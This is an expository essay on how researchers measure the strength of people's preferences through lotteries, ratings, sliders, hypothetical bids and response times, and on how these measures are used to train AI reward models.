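Knudson and colleagues recover the size by adding a known amount to each total before recording its sign. The amount can be random, like the prices offered to Tom, or the same every time. Because the lists are random, the totals follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the size of x. If 84% of them fall below a threshold of 1, the size is about 1, and if 69% do, it is about 2. When the size is known to lie between r and R, estimating it to within δ takes on the order of R⁴/(r²δ²) measurements. In the version with flats, the added amount would be a difference in price, and the weights would be in pounds.

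This kind of noise has a great advantage over human error. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on One-Bit Compressed Sensing of Approximately Sparse Signals* (2026) points out that an engineer can design the added noise and knows its exact value in every measurement, which isn't true of ordinary noise. Similarly, a researcher who sets random prices doesn't have to guess the shape of the noise or estimate β. The design therefore answers Michell's complaint that psychometricians derive measurements from errors they know little about.

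### Attitudes to risk

All the lottery methods assume that people value a lottery at the average value of its outcomes. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, show how this assumption can fail. Suppose someone is indifferent between three oranges for certain and a coin flip for eight oranges or none. The lottery method implies that going from zero oranges to three is worth as much to them as going from three to eight.

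That may be true, because people often care less about each additional orange. But the person might value every orange equally and dislike gambling. Going from three oranges to eight would then be worth five-thirds as much as going from zero to three, and they would take the three oranges only to avoid the risk. The choice is the same in both cases, so the lottery doesn't show which explanation is right.

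Dyer and Sarin turn this into a formula. Let r be the usual measure of risk aversion, which an economist calculates from choices between lotteries. They show that, for x oranges,

r(x) = m(x) + v′(x) · r_v

Here m measures how quickly further oranges lose value, v′ is the value of one more orange, and r_v is the person's attitude to risk itself. Lottery choices reveal only r. This resembles the problem of separating β from Δ, and it affects even a perfectly consistent person because it doesn't arise from errors. If Tom dislikes risk, he might refuse the lottery until p reaches 70% even though B's value is halfway between those of C and A. The observer would then report that the gap between C and B was 2.3 times the gap between B and A, when the two were equal.

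Researchers have long disputed whether lotteries measure strength of preference at all. Dyer and Sarin report that the economist John Harsanyi thought choices between lotteries should depend only on how strongly people prefer the outcomes, while Daniel Ellsberg and Peter Fishburn disagreed because the axioms that define strength of preference don't involve risk. Alaoui and Penta (2025) argue in *What's in a u?* that a person's attitude to risk depends partly on the declining value of extra money and partly on an independent attitude to "pure risk".

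One possible correction is to measure the attitude to risk separately. Dyer and Sarin describe someone choosing a car who can answer lottery questions about its cost but not about its appearance. The analyst could compare the buyer's lottery choices about cost with direct judgments of how much each saving matters, and work out r_v from the difference. They propose applying the same r_v to appearance, which works only if a person's attitude to risk is the same whatever is at stake. They offer this as a conjecture to test. The method also requires some direct judgments of strength of preference, so choices alone are not enough.

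People may also misjudge probabilities, for example by treating a chance of 1 in 1,000 as 1 in 100. Their choices would then make the dangerous medical advice seem ten times as bad, relative to the misspelling, as they really consider it. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) describes a method that chooses lottery questions to narrow down both how people value outcomes and how they distort probabilities. It also warns that approximating the value and probability curves with straight segments can make an answer appear to point in the wrong direction.

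The objection about risk does not apply to questions about gardens and commutes, or to random prices, if the person knows exactly what each option contains. It does apply to the doctor's decisions, because Laidlaw and Russell assume expected utility throughout.

### Choices that cannot be varied

Many choices don't allow any of these designs. An analyst working from a record of old choices can't go back and ask a different question. Nobody can offer a patient a real lottery between recovery and death, or find a series of jobs that differ only by small steps in how interesting they are. Even for ordinary products, the exact question an algorithm needs may be awkward to ask. Wei and colleagues note that the same cut can come from a simple pair of products or a realistic one, and that the simple pair is easier to judge but less like anything on sale.

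Researchers can use hypothetical options instead, but Laidlaw and Russell warn that people may judge a described option differently from one they experience. They prefer to observe decisions that people make anyway, though researchers then can't control how uncertain those decisions are. If nearly all the cases are clear, p_c is small and the observer may have to wait a long time for an informative one. Knudson and colleagues mention a similar limit in engineering, where the yes-or-no answer sometimes arises naturally and the engineer can't add a threshold first.

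## Asking people how much they prefer an option: ratings and willingness to pay

An analyst who can't vary the options can still ask people how much better one is than the other. Suppose Tom always picks the correctly spelled answer over the misspelled one, and the safe medical answer over the dangerous one. His two records of choices are identical, but he can say that good spelling makes an answer slightly better and safe advice makes it far better. He could also say he would pay 10p for the spelling and £100 for the advice. Neither reply depends on his making mistakes, so the analyst can use both methods even though his choices are consistent.

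If Tom carelessly says "slightly" when he means "very much", nothing happens to him, whereas if he chooses badly he ends up with the worse option. He may also find the question hard, since people rarely have to put a number on a preference. Researchers therefore have to check whether such judgements reflect how much people value the options, and the assumptions they need depend on the question's format.

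### What each format assumes

With a rating scale, a person gives each option a number and the analyst subtracts one number from the other. If Maya rates three answers 2, 3 and 5 out of 5, the second gap is twice as large as the first. That is correct only if every step on the scale is worth the same to her, and she may give a 5 to anything she has no complaints about. Ratings also miss small differences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found that when two chatbot answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

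In a graded comparison, people say whether one option is slightly better, better or much better than the other. The analyst assumes that people have thresholds between these grades, so each answer places the gap in value within a range. For example, they might say "slightly better" for gaps below 1, "better" for gaps from 1 to 3 and "much better" for anything larger. The top range has no upper limit, so gaps of 4 and 400 get the same grade, just as they would produce the same error-free choices.

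A slider replaces the grades with a position. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, model the position, measured from the centre, as

position = gap / (α × largest gap)

The largest gap is between the best and worst options available, and α is the fraction of that gap at which the person pushes the slider to the end. If the largest gap is 10 and α is 0.5, a gap of 2 moves the slider 40% of the way, a gap of 4 moves it 80%, and a gap of 5 or more moves it to the end. When the slider stops before the end, one error-free answer gives an equation for the gap, whereas a choice shows only which option the person values more.

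Willingness to pay has no upper limit except the person's budget. Bids can also be compared as ratios, so £10 is twice £5, whereas a rating like "much better" has no numerical ratio to other ratings. Money also provides a common unit for improvements as different as spelling and medical advice. But the analyst has to assume that an extra pound is worth the same to the person however much they are already paying, an assumption economists call quasi-linear utility.

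### Judging the strength of preferences between lotteries

In *Beyond choice*, Butler, Isoni and colleagues (2013) tested a slider on 138 people at the University of East Anglia. Each person made 100 choices between lotteries by dragging a button from the centre of a bar towards the lottery they preferred. As the button moved, the text beside it changed from "slightly better" to "better", "much better" and "very much better". The experimenters then picked one of the 100 choices at random and paid whatever the chosen lottery yielded. This gave people a reason to choose well, but how far they dragged the button did not affect their pay.

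In some pairs, one lottery was plainly better because it offered the same chance of a larger prize. Nearly everyone preferred it, whether the prize was £1 or £10 larger, but the grades they gave were quite different.

| Better lottery | Worse lottery | Difference in average payout | People who preferred the better lottery | People who called it "slightly better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% chance of £16 | 15% chance of £15 | £0.15 | 67 of 68 | 39 |
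| 35% chance of £36 | 35% chance of £35 | £0.35 | 68 of 69 | 32 |
| 15% chance of £25 | 15% chance of £15 | £1.50 | 68 of 68 | 15 |
| 35% chance of £45 | 35% chance of £35 | £3.50 | 68 of 69 | 7 |

This is the strongest evidence that direct questions can tell apart preferences that choices can't. One group judged the lotteries with a 15% chance and another judged those with a 35% chance, so the pattern holds even between people who saw different questions. Within each group, people also gave significantly stronger ratings to the larger improvement in all eight comparisons that Butler and colleagues made. The response was weak, though. Of the 68 people in the first group, 32 gave an extra £10 the same grade as an extra £1.

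Some people seem to have reported how sure they were instead of how much they cared. Twelve of the 68 called a 15% chance of £16 "very much better" than a 15% chance of £15. The difference is worth only 15p on average, but the better lottery is obvious. People pushed the button all the way to the end 1,359 times, and in 883 of those cases one lottery was plainly better. Butler and colleagues report that in later studies it helped to show people an example of the difference between strength of preference and confidence. This confusion is serious because confidence in a choice is probably close to what choice frequencies already measure.

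The ratings also made it possible to test expected utility theory in a way that choices alone could not. People compared a coin flip between £25 and £12 with a 60% chance of £25. They also compared £12 for certain with a 20% chance of £25. Under the theory, the gap in value is exactly twice as large in the second pair. The choices could not test this, since 93% of people preferred the safer lottery in the first pair and 91% did in the second. But people rated their preference as weaker in the second pair, whereas the theory predicts a stronger one.

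That could mean that expected utility theory is wrong or that the ratings don't follow differences in utility. Butler and colleagues favour the first explanation, and pairs on which people disagreed more give it some support. In one of these pairs, 66% preferred the safer lottery, and in another 38% did, although the theory predicts that each person will prefer the safer lottery in both or in neither.

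Another result is harder to reconcile with reading the ratings as gaps in value. One group judged a 25% chance of £40 and a 90% chance of £10, each against £8 for certain and against £4 for certain. The chance of £40 did better against £8, but the chance of £10 did better against £4. If the ratings measured gaps on a single scale, the same lottery would have done better in both comparisons. Butler and colleagues connect this with how similar the options are, since people respond more sharply to a change in a sure amount when the lottery resembles a sure amount. Whatever the cause, an analyst who subtracted these ratings would get contradictory values for the two lotteries. The slider seems good at showing which of two similar gaps is larger, but much less good at measuring how large a gap is.

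### Bidding against a random price

Butler and colleagues also asked people to state their strength of preference in pounds, but the amounts disagreed systematically with people's choices. Money has an advantage over grades because an experimenter can use it to reward honest answers. Economists still use a procedure for this that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964.

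Suppose Tom has B, and having A instead is worth £30 to him. He states the most he would pay to swap B for A. The experimenter then draws a random price between £0 and £100. If the price is no higher than Tom's bid, he pays that price and makes the swap. Otherwise, he keeps B and his money. This resembles the random-price questions described earlier, except that Tom states his limit once instead of answering yes or no to each price.

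The bid decides whether Tom buys, but not what he pays. If he bids £40, the extra £10 matters only when the price falls between £30 and £40, and then he pays about £35 for something worth £30. If he bids £20, he misses the prices between £20 and £30, at which he would have gained about £5. Either mistake affects 10% of draws, so it costs him 50p on average. For a bid of b pounds, his average gain is

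(30b − b²/2) / 100

This reaches its maximum of £4.50 when b is 30, so his best bid is his true value.

However, Tom's average payoff changes little near its maximum. A bid of £25 or £35 costs him only 12.5p on average, so he has little reason to work out his value carefully. The rules are also unfamiliar. When haggling in a market, people do well to start below what the thing is worth to them, and anyone who brings that habit to the experiment will bid too low.

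People's bids for lotteries can also contradict their choices. Butler and colleagues describe a well-known pattern called preference reversal, in which people put a higher price on a small chance of a large prize than on a large chance of a modest one, but choose the second lottery when offered both. The prices and the choice can't both reflect one fixed set of values. Even in theory, an honest bid for a lottery is sure to be the best bid only for someone who follows expected utility theory, because the random price turns the procedure into another lottery.

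The experimenter also has to be able to deliver A, which is easy if A is a mug but difficult if A is a better answer to a stranger's question. This is one reason AI researchers who use willingness to pay have settled for hypothetical bids.

### Willingness to pay for better chatbot answers

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum of MIT prove that a training method can't always pick the best of the language models available to the developer if it uses only data on which of two answers to the same question is better.

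The proof uses only two models and two questions. Suppose Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question and Model 2 gives the better answer to a question about poetry. Two developers agree about which answers are better, but one prefers Model 1 because she cares more about medicine, and the other prefers Model 2 because he cares more about poetry. Both would supply the same comparisons, however many were collected, so any method that relies on them must pick the same model for both developers and be wrong for one.

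The theorem shows that comparisons can fail to identify the better model, but it doesn't show how often they do. If one model gives better answers to every question, comparisons are enough to identify it. The proof also treats comparisons as error-free, so it doesn't by itself rule out inferring how much better one answer is from how often people make errors. The two developers can even agree about every lottery between answers to the same question and still disagree about the models. To tell the developers apart, a lottery question would have to involve both medicine and poetry.

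Whitfill and Slocum then prove that honest bids on every pair of answers would solve the problem. Their method finds rewards whose differences match the bids as closely as possible, then chooses the model with the highest average reward. The result requires utility to be quasi-linear and a model's value to be the sum of the values of its answers to separate questions.

The bids came from five hired labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, who judged more than 25,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, they picked the better answer and stated the most they would happily spend to get it instead of the other, though nobody actually paid. For part of the data, they valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. Bidding added an estimated 6–10% to the time each pair took. Each pair in the training data has a bid from only one labeller. On a small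 set that several labellers judged, they agreed about 67% of the time.

The bids look sensible in the two examples that Whitfill and Slocum give. A labeller bid 6.34 for a full answer about data structures when the alternative was a spreadsheet error message, and 0.13 for a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family".

To test the quality of the bids, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the choices and another on the bids, then used each to predict bids on pairs that neither had seen. The model trained on bids had a 55.92% lower mean squared error. The bids therefore contain information that the choices don't. But this test only measures how well the models predict bids. If the labellers bid more for longer answers regardless of quality, a model trained on their bids would learn that pattern and still predict bids more accurately.

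They also argue that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong because the bids have a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. But the model assumes a logistic curve only for the noise in repeated choices between the same two options. It doesn't restrict how the gap between options varies from pair to pair, so the spread of bids across thousands of different pairs doesn't test it.

### What training on bids achieved

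Whitfill and Slocum compared two versions of direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The ordinary version uses only which answer won, while theirs is designed to match the size of the bid.

Whitfill and Slocum's most convincing experiment used two models that differed on only three questions, so a labeller could compare the models as a whole. In 401 cases, the version that used bids favoured the model the labeller preferred 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the version that used choices. In the 48 cases where the two versions disagreed, the bids were right 91.7% of the time and the choices 33.3%. These results are good evidence that bids capture tradeoffs that choices miss. The advantage may be somewhat inflated, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded this one after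 it looked promising.

In another experiment, a reward model replaced the labellers and supplied the exact gap for each pair. A chatbot trained on these gaps earned 50% more reward than one trained only on the winners, and did better after 2,000 training steps than the other did after 14,000. Perfect bids would bring roughly this much improvement, but real bids are far from perfect.

The last experiment trained a chatbot on the real bids. The table shows the results on held-out pairs and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a chatbot's answers with GPT-4's.

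| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on bids |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, with pairs weighted by bid | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, with pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

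As one would hope, the chatbot trained on bids was right more often on the pairs that mattered, though it was not right more often overall and did worse on style. The differences are small, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error. Both chatbots were close to guessing overall. When they changed how far training could move the chatbot from its starting point, the first row went from 50% against 65% at one setting to 34% for both at another. The chatbot trained on bids stayed ahead on the weighted measures at all three settings, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

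### Sliders and grades in AI training

AI researchers were asking for strength of preference before this. In 2021 Wilde and colleagues used their slider to teach a robot how someone wanted it to serve a drink. In simulations of a driving task, 20 slider answers gave a better estimate of a person's priorities than 20 answers of "A", "B" or "about equal". They then ran studies with 18 and 14 people, where slider answers led to significantly better predictions of people's later answers, although those later answers were also given on the slider.

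People found choosing easier than using the slider, and using the slider did not leave them significantly happier with the robot's final behavior. Their slider answers were also noisy. Wilde and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 0.35 for real people, on a slider running from −1 to 1. At that level of noise, someone who means to put the slider at 0.5 would land outside the range from 0.15 to 0.85 about a third of the time.

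Developers of language models have mostly used grades. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia asked three to five annotators to grade which answer in each pair was better and by how much, from "slightly better" to "much better". The annotators' agreement was 0.489, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped the pairs where even those were far apart, which raised agreement to 0.843. Removing disagreements necessarily raises agreement, so 0.489 is a better guide to how well people agree about strength of preference.

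They tried two ways of using the grades in a Bradley–Terry model. The margin version requires the winning answer's reward to exceed the other's by an amount that increases with the grade. The weighted version gives a "much better" pair three times the weight of a "slightly better" one. On RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model ranks two answers correctly, the plain model and the margin version both scored 91.5, and the weighted version scored 92.7. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes another option, soft labels, which might treat a strong preference as a 95% chance of winning and a slight one as 65%.

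In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that developers make up these margins, weights and percentages. Their model instead uses the data to estimate thresholds, which are the gaps in reward at which annotators move from one grade to the next. If the rewards and thresholds sort every pair into the right grade, the best estimates are infinite, as they were for Tom's error-free record. They therefore add a penalty that keeps the thresholds finite. The grades can then show which gaps are larger, but the overall scale depends partly on the penalty.

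In one comparison on RewardBench, their model made 282 errors and a plain Bradley–Terry model made 433. Their model had the best average score in 7 of 12 comparisons against methods with fixed margins, weights or soft labels, and other versions of their own approach. It predicted the exact grade for 30% of held-out pairs and came within one grade for 72.5%. When it ranked two answers wrongly, it was wrong by a much smaller margin than the plain model, though this may be partly because its rewards are on a smaller scale.

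The results in *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) are less encouraging. *ResponseRank* used a dataset in which annotators marked each preference as slight or clear. Training a reward model to give clear preferences larger reward gaps improved its accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using the level of agreement among four annotators instead improved accuracy by 3.0 points. Agreement is a choice frequency across people, so frequencies were more useful here than asking. The comparison somewhat favors agreement, though, because it combines four people's answers, while a label of "slight" or "clear" comes from one.

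Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove in *When Less Is More* that discarding the grades can even make a ranking more accurate. In their model, the gap between two options affects which one a person prefers, but not how strongly they say they prefer it. If "slightly" counts as 1 and "strongly" as 2, one person who says "strongly" for no good reason cancels out two who say "slightly", so counting how often each option is preferred is more reliable. The result is a reason to be wary of grades from careless annotators, but it doesn't apply when larger gaps get higher grades, as they did in the lottery experiment.

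Most of these studies score a reward model by how often it ranks two answers correctly, which is a poor test of whether it captures how strongly people prefer one answer to the other.

### Unstable answers, personal scales and inflated bids

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that many ratings measure a preference. They looked for cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same content more than once on a scale from 0 to 100. One annotator rated an identical reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. When two requests meant the same thing, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

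Random fluctuations would average out over enough ratings, but Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the others, a difference that averaging would not remove. One reply is that a greeting gives people almost nothing to rate, and that comparing two answers side by side is easier than scoring one alone. But *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators do not notice when someone swaps the preference they have given, which counts against choices as much as ratings.

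People also use scales differently. If Maya bids £1, £2 and £3 for three improvements and Tom bids £10, £20 and £30, Tom may care no more about them than Maya does. Whitfill and Slocum correct for this by dividing each labeller's bids by their standard deviation, which makes Maya's and Tom's bids identical. The correction goes wrong if labellers see different material. Someone who judged only medical answers would have good reason to bid more, and dividing by the standard deviation would hide that difference.

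To test what happens when annotators misuse the grading scale, Afsharrad and colleagues shifted grades by one level. Even when they shifted every grade, the reward model ranked answers about as well as before, because its thresholds shifted too. But the model learns one set of thresholds for all annotators, so it can't fit both a generous annotator and a strict one.

Bids also depend on wealth, because money means less to the rich. If the value of money grows with the logarithm of wealth, someone with ten times as much money would bid ten times as much for the same improvement. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference as well, but a company that pooled its users' raw bids would give richer users more influence.

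Under the same assumption, large bids also understate how much more a person values one improvement than another. Someone with £10,000 who would pay £99.50 for one improvement would pay £6,321 for an improvement worth 100 times as much to them, only 64 times as much money. This hardly matters for bids of a few pounds, but it would matter for advice that could save the bidder's life.

People also tend to name higher prices when they won't have to pay, though Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research for the view that real and hypothetical bids usually differ little. If every hypothetical bid were twice too high, the ratios between bids would still be right. Uneven inflation is more worrying because it changes those ratios. A labeller who would really pay £2 for better style and £20 for safer advice might say £3 and £60, because they can express concern for safety without paying for it. The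 ratio would then be 20 instead of 10.

Bids can also be biased in the opposite direction because they respond too little to quantity. Someone might bid £5 to correct one dangerous answer and £8 to correct a hundred. Valuing answers one pair at a time avoids that mistake, but a labeller could still bid £5 to avoid advice that would make someone ill and £8 to avoid advice that would kill them. Those bids would rank the two improvements correctly but make them look far too similar. A researcher can check for this by asking the same person to bid to avoid a 1% chance and a 10% chance of the same harm. If both bids are small relative to the person's wealth, the second should be about ten times the first.

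## Inferring strength of preference from response times

People asked to price or grade an option may misjudge or exaggerate its value. The time they take to choose is another clue to the strength of their preference, and a researcher can record it without asking more questions. Suppose Tom always picks A over B and C over D, but takes twice as long to choose between A and B. The extra time suggests that A and B are closer in value to him than C and D are, which his choices alone would not show.

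Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, describe two people, Anne and Bob, who both turn down $25 today for $40 in two weeks. Anne decides in 5 seconds and Bob in 10, so Anne is probably more patient. Konovalov and Krajbich tested this idea on choices about risk, delayed payments and sharing money, with 30 to 61 people in each experiment. On questions where most people chose the same option, ranking people by speed agreed significantly with ranking them by all their choices. People were also more likely to reverse a slow choice when they saw the same question again. Speed therefore carries some information even when choices are nearly uniform, but converting a response time into a difference in value requires a model.

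### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff published in 1978, treats a choice as a gradual build-up of evidence. The total starts at zero and moves towards A at an average rate v, called the drift rate, while random fluctuations push it up and down. The person chooses A if the total reaches +a first, and B if it reaches −a first. The drift rate is proportional to the value gap. The boundary a represents caution, or how much evidence the person wants before deciding.

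When the fluctuations have a variance of 1 per unit of time, the model gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av)

The formula for choices is the logit model with 2av in place of βΔ. The probability of choosing A minus the probability of choosing B is tanh(av), which rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. At the moment of decision the total is either +a or −a, so on average it is a × tanh(av). The total grows by v per unit of time on average, so the mean time is a × tanh(av) / v. For a tie, the mean time is a².

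| Drift rate v (a = 1) | Choices of the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.999% | 0.17 |

Doubling v from 3 to 6 hardly changes the choices but halves the mean response time. Someone with a v of 3 errs about once in 400 choices, and someone with a v of 6 about once in 160,000, so a hundred choices from either would usually contain no errors. Once errors are rare, the error rate falls exponentially as v grows, while the mean response time falls only in proportion to 1/v.

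Rearranging the two formulas gives

v/a = [P(A over B) − P(B over A)] / mean decision time

The numerator of this fraction is 1 when the record has no errors. If Tom's hundred choices of A took 0.17 on average, the estimate of v/a is about 6, whereas his choices alone gave an infinite estimate. The table below shows how many comparisons an observer would need to measure a gap to within 10%, with and without response times.

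| βΔ (= 2av) | Comparisons needed, choices only | Comparisons needed, choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510 | 430 |
| 2.4 | 230 | 100 |
| 5 | 600 | 41 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 20 |

So in this model, consistency no longer makes it hard to measure the strength of preference between a fixed pair of options. The figures for response times are a best case, because they assume that the model is exactly right and that the recorded times include only the time spent deciding.

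Response times also depend on a person's caution, a, which makes it harder to infer the drift rate, v. If the person makes some errors, an observer can work out both a and v by estimating av from the choices and a/v from the times. If the person makes no errors, the observer can infer only a/v from the mean time. Someone with an a of 2 and a v of 6 takes as long on average as someone with an a of 1 and a v of 3, though the drift rate is twice as large. The observer could still distinguish them by the spread of their times, since the more cautious person's times would vary about half as much, but this requires timing data with very little noise.

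### What follows without a formula for the noise

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) assumes much less. In its model, the gap in value that a person feels between the options varies from one occasion to the next, in a pattern the observer doesn't know, and the person decides faster when the gap at that moment is larger.

Without response times, an analyst can't be sure even which of two options someone values more on average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between 1 for certain and a 5% chance of 20. The person's attitude to risk varies, and they take the certain amount 60% of the time. On the other occasions they prefer the lottery by so much that its average value to them is higher. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise, as the logit and probit models do, would wrongly conclude that they value the certain amount more.

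The test counts only the choices that the person made within a given time limit. If A leads B in that count at every possible limit, A's average value is at least as high as B's, whatever the shape of the noise. In the lottery example, the person's fastest choices are all for the lottery, but most of their choices overall are for the certain amount, so the test is inconclusive.

An analyst who assumes the noise is symmetric can also use response times to compare the sizes of gaps in value. The comparison uses a percentile of the times rather than their average, and a shorter time at that percentile means a larger gap. If a person chooses A with probability p, the analyst uses the (1−p)/p percentile of the times for those choices, which is the 25th percentile when p is 80% and the 67th when p is 60%.

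If the noise also has the same shape for every pair, an analyst can use response times to predict how often someone will choose A over B when they have only compared each with C. Suppose they choose A over C 90% of the time and B over C 75% of the time. The analyst first finds the time within which they make 1/(2 × 0.75), or two-thirds, of their choices of B over C. If that time is 4 seconds, and they make 80% of their choices of A over C within 4 seconds, they should choose A over B 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of the time. The analyst doesn't have to choose between logit and probit, a choice that matters most when someone almost always picks the same option.

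These results are least useful for someone like Tom. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that the person sometimes chooses each option, and the response-time percentile they use approaches zero as p approaches 1. For someone who chooses A 99.9% of the time, that percentile depends on the fastest one in a thousand of those choices, which may well be accidental clicks.

*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) generalises the approach. If analysts knew exactly how response times depend on gaps in value, they could recover the whole distribution of gaps. If they know only that larger gaps produce faster choices, they can learn only what would stay true however the scale were stretched. Suppose Tom chooses faster between C and D than between A and B at every percentile, and response times depend on gaps in the same way for both pairs. Then the gap between C and D is larger on average,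 but how many times larger depends on the exact formula relating times to gaps.

Published formulas differ in how they convert response times into gaps in value. Under the drift-diffusion model, if an error-free chooser takes half as long over a pair of options, the gap between them is twice as large. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which the mean time falls exponentially as the gap grows, so halving the time adds a fixed amount to the gap. If Tom takes 8, 4 and 2 seconds over three pairs, the largest gap is four times the smallest under the drift-diffusion model, while under the other model the gaps rise in equal steps. Shorter times mean larger gaps in both models, so the times still rank the gaps. That ranking is much more informative than a ranking of options, and with a rich enough set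 of options it can determine the whole value scale.

### Learning faster from strong preferences

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the drift-diffusion model to an algorithm that has limited time to find the option a person likes best. One example is an online shop whose customers skip nearly every recommended product. The skips look alike, but a customer who hesitates before skipping a product probably came closer to buying it.

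For each question, the algorithm codes a choice of one option as +1 and of the other as −1, then estimates v/a by dividing the average choice by the average decision time. A linear regression then finds the weights for the options' features that best explain these estimates. The algorithm discards the options that look worst, asks more questions about the rest, and repeats until one is left.

In simulations, Li and colleagues made preferences stronger by multiplying all the gaps by the same number. At first, this helped a learner that used only choices to identify the best option, because that option stood out more. As preferences grew stronger still, the learner got worse, because the choices were too uniform to be informative. A learner that also used response times did better, particularly when preferences were strong.

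The learner could ask about near-ties instead, but Li and colleagues point out that it doesn't know in advance which pairs those are, and that people take longer to decide between them. With an a of 1, a tie takes six times as long as a pair with a v of 6. When a is known, the standard error of the estimated v is one divided by the square root of the total decision time. A minute of decision time therefore gives an equally precise estimate of v whether the person spends it on a few hard questions or many easy ones.

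Li and colleagues also fitted the model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times, then simulated that participant's answers. Using response times made the learner more accurate on all three datasets, even when it didn't subtract the time people spend taking in the question. But the simulated answers followed the model by construction, so this doesn't test whether real answers do. Subtracting the time spent taking in the question also matters more for measuring gaps than for finding the best option. If taking in the question adds 0.5 to mean decision times of 0.33 and 0.17, a gap twice as large appears only about 25% larger.

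This method calculates its ratio from repeated answers to the same question, but datasets for training AI systems usually have one answer per pair. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) solve this by making rough estimates of the rewards and expected times, then refining the rewards with a formula in which small errors in the rough estimates barely affect the result. They prove that, when rewards depend linearly on the options' features, the estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards if only choices are used, and much more slowly if response times are included. Their method also did better than choices alone on a dataset of computer-generated images, but they simulated the response times and took the true values from an existing reward model.

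*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) provides some evidence from real response times, using an experiment in which people chose between earlier and later payments. The model was fitted to 100 of each person's choices and predicted another 40 with an average error rate of 6%, lower than the same approach without response times. Including response times also raised the estimated discount factors, the weight people give to later payments. The better predictions of choices are encouraging, but they don't directly confirm the sizes of the gaps in value between options.

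Response times may also help when people disagree, for example by showing whether commuters who split 60–40 between bus and car are wavering or firmly divided. With an a of 1, wavering commuters would take about 0.99 to decide, and firm ones with a v of 6 would take 0.17. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) develops a method for recovering the average preference of such a group without knowing who gave which answer, even when the boundary they share is unknown. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses response times to help a model adapt to a new type of person from example comparisons, and proves that choices alone can't always make this possible. Standard preference datasets for language models don't include response times, so developers would first have to start recording them.

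### Ranking comparisons by speed

ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, infers strength of preference from response times without specifying a formula that relates the two. It assumes only that faster choices indicate stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. It sorts each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to assign larger reward gaps between the options in faster choices.

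Suppose a group has two comparisons, and the reward model puts the chosen answer ahead by s₁ in the faster one and s₂ in the slower one. The training formula gives the observed order a probability of

[exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1)] × [exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)]

The 1s represent an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. It always comes last, which penalises the model for preferring the wrong answer. If the faster choice has a gap of 2 and the slower one a gap of 1, the probability is 49%. Swapping the gaps lowers it to 22%, so training favours the larger gap for the faster choice. With only one comparison in the group, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

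Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank on three kinds of simulated choosers. Two erred about 8% of the time, and the third never erred and had exact timing. Each group of comparisons had its own random speed, to mimic differences between annotators. They scored each method by how well the inferred sizes of the gaps correlated with the true ones. ResponseRank matched a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full dataset with only 61–83% of the data, and its advantage was largest for the choosers who never erred. The grouping was essential, since pooling everyone's times gave little improvement over Bradley–Terry. A rival method that assumed a fixed formula for times did worse than a model that ignored them.

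The Bradley–Terry model also scored above zero in every simulation, including the one without errors. It therefore learned something about strength of preference, even though each choice alone reveals only which option is preferred. It could do so because a reward model gives similar options similar rewards, so it can't widen the gap between two rewards without changing others. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this information can be weak and depends on the data and the design of the model. For example, if people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, their choices don't link the reward scale for poems to the one for code.

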